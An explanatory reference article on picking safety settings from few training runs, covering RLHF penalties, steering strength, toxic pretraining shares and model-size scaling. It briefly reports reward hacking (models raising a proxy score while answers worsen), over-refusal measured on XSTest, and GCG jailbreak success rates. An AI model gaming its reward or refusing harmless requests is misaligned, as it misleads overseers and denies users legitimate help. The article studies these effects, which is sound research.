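# Finding the best safety setting from a few training runs: when a fitted optimum can be trusted

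## Safety settings, sweeps and what "best" means

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions fit the training text. Engineers choose other numbers themselves, such as how fast the model learns or how heavily training punishes a bad answer. Machine-learning researchers call these hyperparameters, but a plainer word is *setting*. A setting is a number that someone chooses before training or use and that changes how the model behaves.

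Some settings directly affect a model's safety, and most of those also affect its usefulness. Researchers usually choose a setting's value by trying a few, sometimes fitting a curve to the results, and recommending the value with the highest measured or fitted score. How far to trust the recommendation depends on what they meant by "best" and on how much can be learned from a few runs.

A penalty weight sets how heavily training penalizes something undesirable. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, tried eight values of one such weight, between 5 and 50, on a small model with half a billion parameters. The model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer at low values, and high values made it over-cautious without making it more harmless.

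A data share sets the fraction of training material that is of a given kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a stage of training in which DeepSeek gave its R1 model roughly three quarters reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. A safety researcher might similarly ask how much toxic text to keep in the training data.

A steering strength applies to a model that has finished training. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes a common method. Researchers run the model on safe and malicious prompts and record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v. Steering means adding α times v to the activations while the model is answering, and the multiplier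 α is the steering strength. If α is too small, the intended behavior does not appear, and if it is too large, the model's output degrades badly.

### How developers train a model to behave

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples after pretraining, the long first stage on general text. After pretraining alone, a model only continues the text it is given. If asked for the capital of France, it may respond with the same question about Germany. To change this in OpenAI's GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with answers that hired labelers had written (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

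*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adds training on people's comparisons of answers, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones. Labelers in the same project ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that labelers preferred. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the language model toward answers that scored well. That score is a *proxy reward*, the quantity that training optimizes in place of what people want. It matches people's preferences only loosely. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose rankings were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. A language model that trains hard enough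 against such a score can keep raising it while its answers get worse. Researchers who study this decline therefore also track a *gold reward*, a better score that stands in for what people want.

*Regularization* means any method that keeps training from optimizing its objective too far. In RLHF, training typically maximizes the reward minus a penalty multiplied by a weight, and that weight is a setting. Ouyang and colleagues used two such weights. One controlled how strongly the model was held near its fine-tuned starting point. The other controlled the influence of ordinary pretraining text, which they mixed back in because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, a loss they call an "alignment tax".

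*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the usual measure of how far the model has moved from that starting point. Write P(x) for the probability that the trained model gives to an output x, and Q(x) for the probability under the reference model, normally the model as it stood before RLHF. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. (Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so this is not a distance in the strict sense.) Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice training code samples outputs from the trained model and averages log P − log Q.

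The *KL coefficient*, usually written β, is the weight on this penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Developers choose β before the run and then measure the divergence that results, which can differ between training methods even when β is the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent model developers leave the penalty out.

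### Sweeps and seeds

A *sweep* is a set of runs that differ only in the value of one or more settings. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) sweeps the weight used to blend a safety-trained model's next-word scores into those of another model. The combined system refused 38.0% of harmful requests at a weight of 0.10 and 91.0% at 0.50, then levelled off, with 90.4% at 0.75. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, whose harmless prompts look suspicious, rose from 6.7% to 24.4% at a weight of 0.50, but on another set of harmless prompts they stayed below 21% at every weight tested.

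That sweep took little compute because it required no retraining. Sweeping a training setting requires a separate training run for each value, which is why so many sweeps are *sparse*, with only a handful of values. Lambert quotes the Olmo 3 team, which tried four learning rates for one stage of a 32-billion-parameter model. Each run used 256 processors for 36 hours, so the four runs together took nearly 37,000 processor-hours.

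A *seed* is the random starting point of a run. It determines, among other things, the order in which the model meets its training examples, and repeating a run with new seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, learned this late. They had spent weeks comparing recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek, and had built five new training sets in response to the differences they saw. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had been interpreting. By their calculation, reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. (Three runs give only a rough idea of the true spread, so these counts are rough too.)

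Test scores also vary by chance, even when the model stays fixed, because models usually pick their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of those tests has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Other tests vary far less, and the Olmo 3 figures that Lambert reproduces range from 0.16 to 1.48 points. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise for their own test and training method, since a figure from another project could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

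### A frontier does not pick a point

Even without noise, a sweep over a safety setting rarely identifies a single best value, because models are judged on at least two qualities. In an invented example, a team tries a safety penalty at three weights and scores each model out of 100 for safety and for capability.

| Penalty weight | Safety | Capability | Equal weights (S + C) | Safety counts double (2S + C) | Capability at least 58? |
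|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70 | 60 | 130 | 200 | yes |
| Medium | 85 | 57 | **142** | 227 | no |
| Strong | 90 | 48 | 138 | **228** | no |

No row beats another on both scores, so all three lie on the *frontier* (many papers call it the Pareto frontier), the set of results that no other available result beats on both safety and capability. The frontier helps rule out bad settings, such as a fourth weight that gave safety 80 and capability 50, since medium is better on both. But it doesn't determine which of the remaining settings is best. Medium is best if the two scores count equally, strong is best if safety counts double, and only mild is allowed if capability must not fall below 58.

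Small changes in these criteria can change which setting is best. Going from medium to strong gains 5 points of safety and loses 9 of capability, so strong is better than medium if a point of safety is worth more than 1.8 points of capability. Two people who valued a point of safety at 1.7 and 1.9 points of capability would recommend different models, even if they agreed on every measurement. Similarly, lowering the capability floor from 58 to 57 changes the choice from mild to medium, which scores 15 points higher on safety.

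A weighted score assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of the other. A limit rules that out beyond some line, which is often closer to what people mean when they call a system safe enough to release. A limit can also select settings that no weighted score can. If we add a setting with safety 87 and capability 52 to the example, it lies on the frontier and a capability floor of 50 selects it, but no weighting does. It overtakes medium only when safety counts more than 2.5 times as much as capability, and strong has already overtaken it at about 1.3.

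Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, frame the whole problem as holding some risks below stated thresholds, then doing as well as possible on everything else. Some methods in safe reinforcement learning adjust the penalty weight during training until such limits hold. But a measured score can clear a threshold by luck. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the task was to choose a setting that preserved a required amount of information. Choosing straight from the estimates violated the requirement in about 27% of 100 trials. Testing each candidate first, and keeping only those that passed with a margin for error, cut that to about 7%. The mild setting above clears its floor by 2 points, which is very weak evidence that it meets the floor if seed noise is like that in the Greek experiments.

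Published sweeps have the same structure. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) trained models at a range of weights between reward and harmlessness, with one seed per weight. As the weight moved, reward rose and harmlessness worsened, and no model dominated another. *BSO* calls a penalty of 30 the "best Pareto point" on its curve, but lower penalties kept the model more helpful, so being on the frontier is not enough to make 30 the best. Calling it the best requires a weighting of the objectives or a limit on one of them.

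### Three claims that sound alike

Once a team has said what "best" means, the sentence "the best value is 30" can still make three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim, the *tested best*, is that 30 scored best among the values tested. To support it, the team needs a definition of "best" fixed before looking at the results, the scores for every value tried, and enough repeats to separate the winner from the runner-up. It also needs fresh test data, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), the search for one steering method found 137 saved versions that beat a plain written safety instruction both at resisting attacks and at avoiding needless refusals. Only 88 of them still did on test data that the search had not used. A rival method produced only 11 such versions, but about 91% of them still beat the instruction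 on the new data.

A stronger claim is that the optimum is about 30, even counting values nobody tried. This usually rests on a *fitted optimum*, the value at which a curve through the results peaks; for a parabola, a short formula gives it. The optimum should be *bracketed*, with clearly worse tested values on both sides. In the invented example, medium is bracketed under equal weights, by 130 and 138. When safety counts double, strong scores best, but it is at the end of the range, so an even stronger penalty might do better. The claim also depends on *curvature*, how sharply results worsen as the setting moves away from the optimum. When the top is nearly flat, a little noise can shift the fitted peak a long way, although missing the true peak then makes little difference to the results. The claim should therefore give a range, and estimating its width takes repeated runs near the peak.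 Testing more values helps but may not be enough. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tried 13 values of β in a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, and still lists as a limitation that its grid was too coarse to locate the boundaries where behavior changed.

The strongest claim is that 30 will also be best for other models, tasks or sizes. Reusing a tuned value in this way is called *transfer*, and more runs on the original model cannot establish that it works. Changing only the task can turn a gain into a loss. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that several strong steering methods improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but substantially lowered them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show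 that the strength at which a given word becomes most likely can shift even from one prompt to the next.

The natural test of transfer is *regret*, which is how much worse the carried-over value does than the best value for the new model and task. Measuring regret requires some kind of sweep on the new model, because one good result doesn't show how other values would have scored. That sweep is usually impractical for the largest models, so developers fit a trend across small models and use it to predict a value for the large one. This is *extrapolation*, the use of a fitted curve outside the tested range.

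## How much toxic text to include in pretraining

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data because they expect a model to imitate its training text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared toxicity filters of different strictness and found that the most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether heavily filtered models are also harder to detoxify after pretraining. If so, the best share of toxic text might be above zero, and they looked for it by pretraining models with different shares.

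### From clean text to one quarter 4chan

Li and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. Every run used the same amount of C4. The 4chan share went from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two seeds at each step. The researchers considered 25% far too much for real use, but included it to make sure the sweep went past the best value.

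Because the toxic text was added on top of the clean text, models with a higher toxic share also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). A separate comparison at equal amounts of training showed little effect on general knowledge. Scores on MMLU rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. There is also a small doubt about the scale of toxic shares, because the 5.6 billion added tokens make up 22% of the largest mixture, or 28% of the clean text, and neither matches the 25% label. The decimal places in any optimum computed from these shares therefore mean little.

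To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. The researchers scored the models' output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, an automated service.

Without any treatment, the models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers also steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads (components that move information between words). With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10% and then went back up, though it stayed lower than in the steered model trained without 4chan text. Li and colleagues call 10% a "sweet spot" for their relatively small models and datasets, and advise practitioners to find their own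 best share by experiment.

Their results for the clean model and the 10% model show the effect of the extra toxic text. The last column is language-model loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Toxic share | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
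| 0% | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At any given steering strength the 10% model is less toxic, but it also loses more of its ability to predict text, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar loss. Weak steering raises loss by about the same amount in both models, and the 10% model does better on both tests. Medium steering of the 10% model gives about the same loss (2.85) as strong steering of the clean model (2.88). In that comparison, the 10% model is still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

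The gain also depends on keeping the steering on, because without it the 10% model is more toxic than the clean one. The researchers attacked both models with GCG, an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests, the gap between the steered models is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that toxic pretraining makes a model more resistant to attack.

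### Why toxic data might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so several concepts must partly share a direction, which is called superposition. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the direction for an unrelated concept, so steering away from toxicity would disturb that concept too.

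They measure the overlap with a quantity called entanglement. Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. Its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j.

A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it points in the same direction as another or in the opposite direction. Some overlap is unavoidable, because with N features in M dimensions the largest overlap is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

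To test the idea, they trained a toy model with 4 dimensions on 12 features, for which that bound is √(8/44), or 0.43. They gave the model very little data for some features, then increased the amount step by step, with ten seeds at each step. As the data increased, the entanglement of those features fell sharply toward the average of the others.

The evidence from the full-size models is more modest. The researchers trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell toxic from harmless statements, each using the activations of a single attention head. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 points. The 25% model also had more heads on which the probes were especially accurate, and steering uses those heads.

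This supports the idea that toxic data sharpens the model's concept of toxicity. But it compares only 0% with 25%, so it can't locate a best share in between. A concept that only gets sharper also doesn't explain why steered toxicity rises again after 10%. Two effects plausibly compete. Adding toxic text makes the untreated model more toxic, but it also makes the toxicity easier to remove, with diminishing returns. The best share would then be where the two effects balance, and it should differ between treatments.

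### Fitting a minimum to five points

Li and colleagues also tried retraining the model, either with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Their published results stop at a 20% toxic share and give one number per cell, without error bars.

| Toxic share | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
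|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | **25.78** | 2.71 | 27.45 | **13.02** | 2.73 |
| 15% | **37.45** | 25.81 | 2.73 | **26.88** | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

The tested best is 15% on Toxigen and 10% on RealToxicityPrompts, for both treatments. To estimate where the minimum lies between tested values, the simplest curve to fit is a parabola,

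y = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the toxic share in percent and y is the toxicity score. Least squares chooses a, b and c to make the sum of squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The slope of the curve at x is b + 2cx. It is zero at the turning point,

x* = −b / (2c).

If c is positive, the curve opens upward and x* is a minimum. The formula still returns a number when c is negative, but x* is then a maximum.

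The fits, standard errors and intervals below are this reference's own calculations from the published table. For DPO on Toxigen, the fitted curve is y = 39.46 − 1.705x + 0.0592x². Its minimum is at 1.705 / (2 × 0.0592), or 14.4%. The table below gives the fitted minimum for all four curves, before and after removing some of the data.

| Curve | Tested best | Fitted minimum, all five points | Without 0% | Without 20% | First three points only |
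|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Toxigen | 15% | 14.4% | 14.1% | 17.2% | no minimum |
| DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| Fine-tuning, Toxigen | 15% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 16.4% | 50.8% |
| Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 9.1% |

With all five points, the minima fall between 12.4% and 14.4%. Leaving out the clean model barely changes them, but leaving out the 20% run moves both Toxigen minima past 16%, because most of the evidence that toxicity rises again comes from that run.

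A team that had stopped at 10% toxic text would have been badly misled by curves fitted to the first three points. The DPO curve on Toxigen bends downward, so it has no minimum. On RealToxicityPrompts, the DPO curve has its minimum at 18.9%, nearly twice the highest share the team would have tested. The fine-tuning curve on Toxigen has its minimum at 50.8%, because the three points lie almost exactly on a straight line. Each fit would still look perfect, because a parabola fitted to three points passes through all of them.

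### How uncertain the minimum is

Fitted minima also move because the scores are noisy. If we know how uncertain b and c are, we can estimate how uncertain x* is. A small error in b moves the turning point by that error divided by −2c, and a small error in c moves it by that error times −x*/c. Combining the two gives an approximate variance,

Var(x*) ≈ [Var(b) + 4x* Cov(b, c) + 4x*² Var(c)] / (4c²),

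and the standard error is its square root. The division by c² is the reason that a nearly flat curve locates its turning point so poorly.

The arithmetic is easier if we measure the toxic share in steps of 5 percentage points from the middle value, so that 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If every score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, then Var(b) is σ²/10, Var(c) is σ²/14, and the covariance of b and c is zero. On this scale, DPO on Toxigen has b = −2.607 and c = 1.479, which puts its turning point 0.881 steps above the middle. If σ is 1 point, the variance of the turning point is (0.1 + 4 × 0.776 / 14) / (4 × 1.479²), or about 0.037, so the standard error is 0.19 steps, or about 1 percentage point of toxic share.

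For fine-tuning on Toxigen, c is only 0.275, and the same noise gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, would run from 5.0% to 20.6%. That looks wide but still informative. In fact it is too optimistic, because the approximation assumes that c is well known, and here it isn't. Its own standard error is 0.267, almost as large as c itself, so the data can't tell this curve from a straight line, which has no turning point. (They can't even tell it from a flat one.)

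Fieller's interval avoids that assumption. It asks, for every possible x, whether the slope there could be zero given the noise. The interval contains every x for which

(b + 2cx)² ≤ k² [Var(b) + 4x Cov(b, c) + 4x² Var(c)],

where k is 1.96 for 95% confidence when the noise is known. If c is more than k standard errors from zero, the answer is an ordinary interval with two ends. Otherwise the interval has no limit on at least one side, and it may include every number there is. An unbounded interval is a useful result, because it means that the sweep hasn't located an optimum.

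| Curve | Standard error (noise of 1 point) | Fieller's 95% interval (noise of 1 point) | Fieller's 95% interval (noise estimated from the scatter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Toxigen | 1.0 | 12.9% to 17.1% | 11.1% and up, no upper limit |
| DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.6 | 12.8% to 15.0% | 12.4% to 16.1% |
| Fine-tuning, Toxigen | 4.0 | every value | 10.5% to 23.8% |
| Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.8 | every value | 10.6% to 17.3% |

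With an assumed noise of 1 point, both DPO curves have a well-located minimum and neither fine-tuning curve does. The fine-tuning result is sensitive to this assumption. On Toxigen, the interval for the fine-tuning minimum is bounded if the noise is below about 0.5 points, while the DPO interval is bounded for noise up to about 2.8 points.

The actual noise could be more or less than 1 point. The choice of 3,000 prompts could by itself give a score near 39 a standard error of up to 0.9 points, and differences between seeds would add to that. But if every model got the same prompts, much of the prompt noise would cancel when the models are compared.

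One could instead estimate the noise from how far the points lie from the fitted curve, as in the last column. But fitting three coefficients to five points leaves only two degrees of freedom, so k rises from 1.96 to 4.30. Fine-tuning then gets bounded intervals because its data happen to lie within about 0.2 points of a parabola, while DPO on Toxigen loses its upper limit because its data scatter by about 1.3 points. Some of that scatter may not be noise. DPO toxicity falls steeply and then rises slowly, and a parabola, being symmetric, can misplace the minimum of such a curve even on noise-free data. Separate results for the two seeds would help show how much of the scatter is noise, although two seeds per share still give only a rough estimate.

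The bounded intervals all exclude 10%, but this is much weaker evidence against the published sweet spot than it seems. The intervals assume that the parabola has the right shape, and at 10% both fitted DPO curves pass above the measured scores. More importantly, the choice between 10% and 15% makes little difference on this model, since the measured scores at those shares differ by at most 0.57 points on any of the four curves. The DPO results do support a best share somewhere in that region, because 5% is about 7 points worse than the tested best and 20% is about 2.5 to 3 points worse. For fine-tuning, the improvement over clean data is only about 2 points, so the best share may not be worth searching for.

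### What a higher toxic share costs

So far "best" has meant least toxic. The tables also show language-model loss, which mostly rises with the share of toxic text in pretraining, from 2.68 to 2.75 under fine-tuning and from 2.71 to 2.75 under DPO (with a small dip at 5%). A developer who cares about both toxicity and loss has to decide how much added loss to accept for a given reduction in toxicity.

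Suppose an increase of 0.01 in loss is as bad as one extra point of toxicity. For DPO on Toxigen, going from 10% to 15% toxic text removes 0.57 points of toxicity but adds 0.01 to the loss, so it is no longer worthwhile. The best tested share moves from 15% to 10%, and the fitted minimum from 14.4% to 12.2%. For fine-tuning on Toxigen, the best tested share drops from 15% to 0%, because even the first 5% of toxic text removes only 0.87 points of toxicity, too little to offset the added loss. The fitted minimum drops from 12.8% to 1.1%.

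That weight on loss is invented, and a lower one would move the choice less. Still, a modest weight moved the fine-tuning optimum by more than 11 percentage points, even though the measurements stayed the same. A recommended share of toxic text therefore has to be given together with the treatment and the weight on loss that it assumes.

### Would the same share work elsewhere?

No published study appears to have repeated the sweep on a larger model. Several studies have tested parts of the idea, mostly by comparing filtered with unfiltered data instead of varying the share of toxic text.

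*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) offers the nearest support for the finding that zero isn't the best share of toxic text. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on either the raw data or only the text rated safest, gave both models safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with the raw data and 43.8% with the safest text alone, so removing everything unsafe made the model easier to misuse. The success rate fell to 20.0% when the researchers rewrote the unsafe text to explain its dangers and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. A sweep that varies only the share of raw toxic text can't find that option.

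In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten material entered training. They introduced it at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until that point. The models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe right after pretraining. The best starting point depended on how the models later generated text. Starting after 20% or 60% worked best with ordinary sampling, but starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that avoids passages the model associates with harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added synthetic text meant to make models better or worse aligned, also found that timing mattered. Placing the text near the end of training changed the models more than spreading it throughout,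 at least before any later training. If timing also matters for raw toxic text, a recommendation to include 10% is incomplete unless it specifies when to add it.

Filtering seems to work better when the aim is to remove knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad data helps suppress tendencies, such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests, but not precise facts that come from a small part of the training data.

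Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reached a compatible result with medical text, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with individual medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Their explanation is that the filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognize toxic text this way, because most of the words in it also occur in harmless text. The argument for keeping some bad data therefore applies to toxicity and similar tendencies, and the best share for one kind of data shouldn't be carried over to another.

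A sweep over image models seems at first to contradict the idea that the best share of toxic data is above zero. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on data with different shares of unsafe images and tested it mostly with prompts designed to draw out unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
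|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Harm rose with every increase in the dose and then levelled off. A second seed reproduced the results at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% to within 0.4 percentage points, and a model three times as large gave similar rates at the two doses tested, 0% and 1.2%. The first column of results agrees with the text experiments, where untreated models also became more toxic as the share rose. The results could only conflict after treatment, and the two projects used different treatments. In the image study, fine-tuning on attractive, safe pictures to improve visual quality made every model less safe and kept the doses in the same order. The researchers also tried steering, by removing a direction associated with unsafe prompts from the encoded prompt, but only on a model trained without unsafe images,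 where it did not reduce harm. The results show that exposure brings no benefit if the later training has some other purpose, but without a comparison across doses they can't show whether exposure would make steering, or later training against unsafe content, more effective.

The image results also test the turning-point formula. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve that rises toward a ceiling of about 27% without turning down. A parabola through the four doses in the table (again this reference's calculation) peaks at a dose of 7.6%, which would mean that adding unsafe images beyond that point makes the model safer. No measurement supports this. Because a parabola must turn somewhere, one fitted to data that level off often turns inside the tested range.

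They also compared two dataset sizes at a fixed amount of training. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in each set, unsafe output was 20.6% for a set of 8 million images and 26.2% for a set of 1 million. When they kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2% instead, the results were similar, at 20.6% and 21.5%. This suggests that a percentage is a better unit to carry over to larger datasets than a count, although it doesn't show that the best percentage stays the same.

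There is some reason to expect the best amount of toxic text to change with the computing budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it, across a wide range of model sizes and training lengths, and found that the best filter depended on this budget. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the raw text than on any filtered version if they trained for long enough.

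The compute needed grows quickly with the amount of text. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on raw text would start to beat training on filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Their filters also target poor quality, such as repetition and text in other languages, and they measured loss, not toxicity, so their results don't show how much 4chan text to include when pretraining a larger model. The results do bear on how much including it would raise the loss. If large, long-trained models absorb unwanted text with little or no increase in loss, the extra loss that favored a lower toxic share in the one-billion-parameter models may shrink, and the best compromise could be a higher share. The effect of scale on how easily a treatment removes the toxicity has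 not been measured.

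## Choosing model size from fitted parabolas

The optima fitted to the toxic-data sweep were uncertain because the measurements were few and noisy. A fitted parabola can misplace the optimum even when the data have no noise. The best-studied example is choosing how large a language model should be, which is a question of capability rather than safety.

A developer usually knows its computing budget in advance, because it has a certain number of processors for a certain number of weeks. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so under a fixed budget C, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. The best size lies between a model too small to learn much from its data and a large one trained on too little text. Developers predict the best size for the largest models from smaller ones.

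Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to make that prediction. They found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a budget ten times larger called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. (Part of the difference came from the learning-rate schedule. The earlier team had used the same one for runs of every length, so short runs did worse than they could have.)

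Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%, so Gopher was too large for its compute budget. But comparing two models doesn't show that 70 billion parameters was the best size, and the fitted estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion.

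### The loss surface and the parabola method

The analysis rests on a formula for a model's loss at the end of training:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β control how fast those terms shrink. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, doubling the model's size cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18%.

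For a fixed budget, D is C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone. Setting its slope to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and the best values are

N* = G · (C/6)^a and D* = (1/G) · (C/6)^b, with a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β),

where G depends on A, B, α and β but not on the budget. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the best token count is therefore a straight line against compute, with slope b. If an estimate gets the height of that line wrong, every prediction is wrong by the same factor. If it gets the slope wrong, the error changes with the budget and eventually grows without limit.

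The parabola method estimates the line without fitting the formula. Researchers choose several budgets and, at each one, train models of different sizes, giving each model as much data as the budget allows. They plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola at each budget and take the size at its turning point as the best. They then draw a straight line through the logarithms of those sizes, or of the matching token counts, and extend it to the budget of the large model. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and found slopes of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.

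Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have since used the same method, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the method goes wrong.

### An error that more runs would not remove

Czech and colleagues calculated losses from the formula, with no noise, and centered every sweep exactly on the true optimum. When α and β were equal, the parabola method recovered the true line almost perfectly. With the published Chinchilla exponents, it found the right slope but too low an intercept, so it underestimated every token count.

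The error comes from the shape of the curve. Write u for ln(N/N*), which is zero at the best size, and R for the part of the loss above E at that size. Along a fixed budget, the formula becomes

L = E + R · (β e^(−αu) + α e^(βu)) / (α + β),

and near the optimum this is approximately

L ≈ E + R · [1 + (αβ/2) · (u² − (α − β)u³/3)].

Without the cubic term this would be a parabola. When α is larger than β, the cubic term makes the curve steeper on the small-model side. With the Chinchilla exponents, a model 16 times too small has 41% more loss above E than the best model, and one 16 times too large has 37% more. Because a parabola is symmetric, fitting one to this curve shifts the estimated minimum toward the gentler side, giving a model that is too large and a token count that is too low. When β is larger, the error goes the other way.

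Suppose the sweep has 15 sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1/k to k times the best one. The fitted turning point then lands at about

u ≈ 0.114 · (α − β) · (ln k)²

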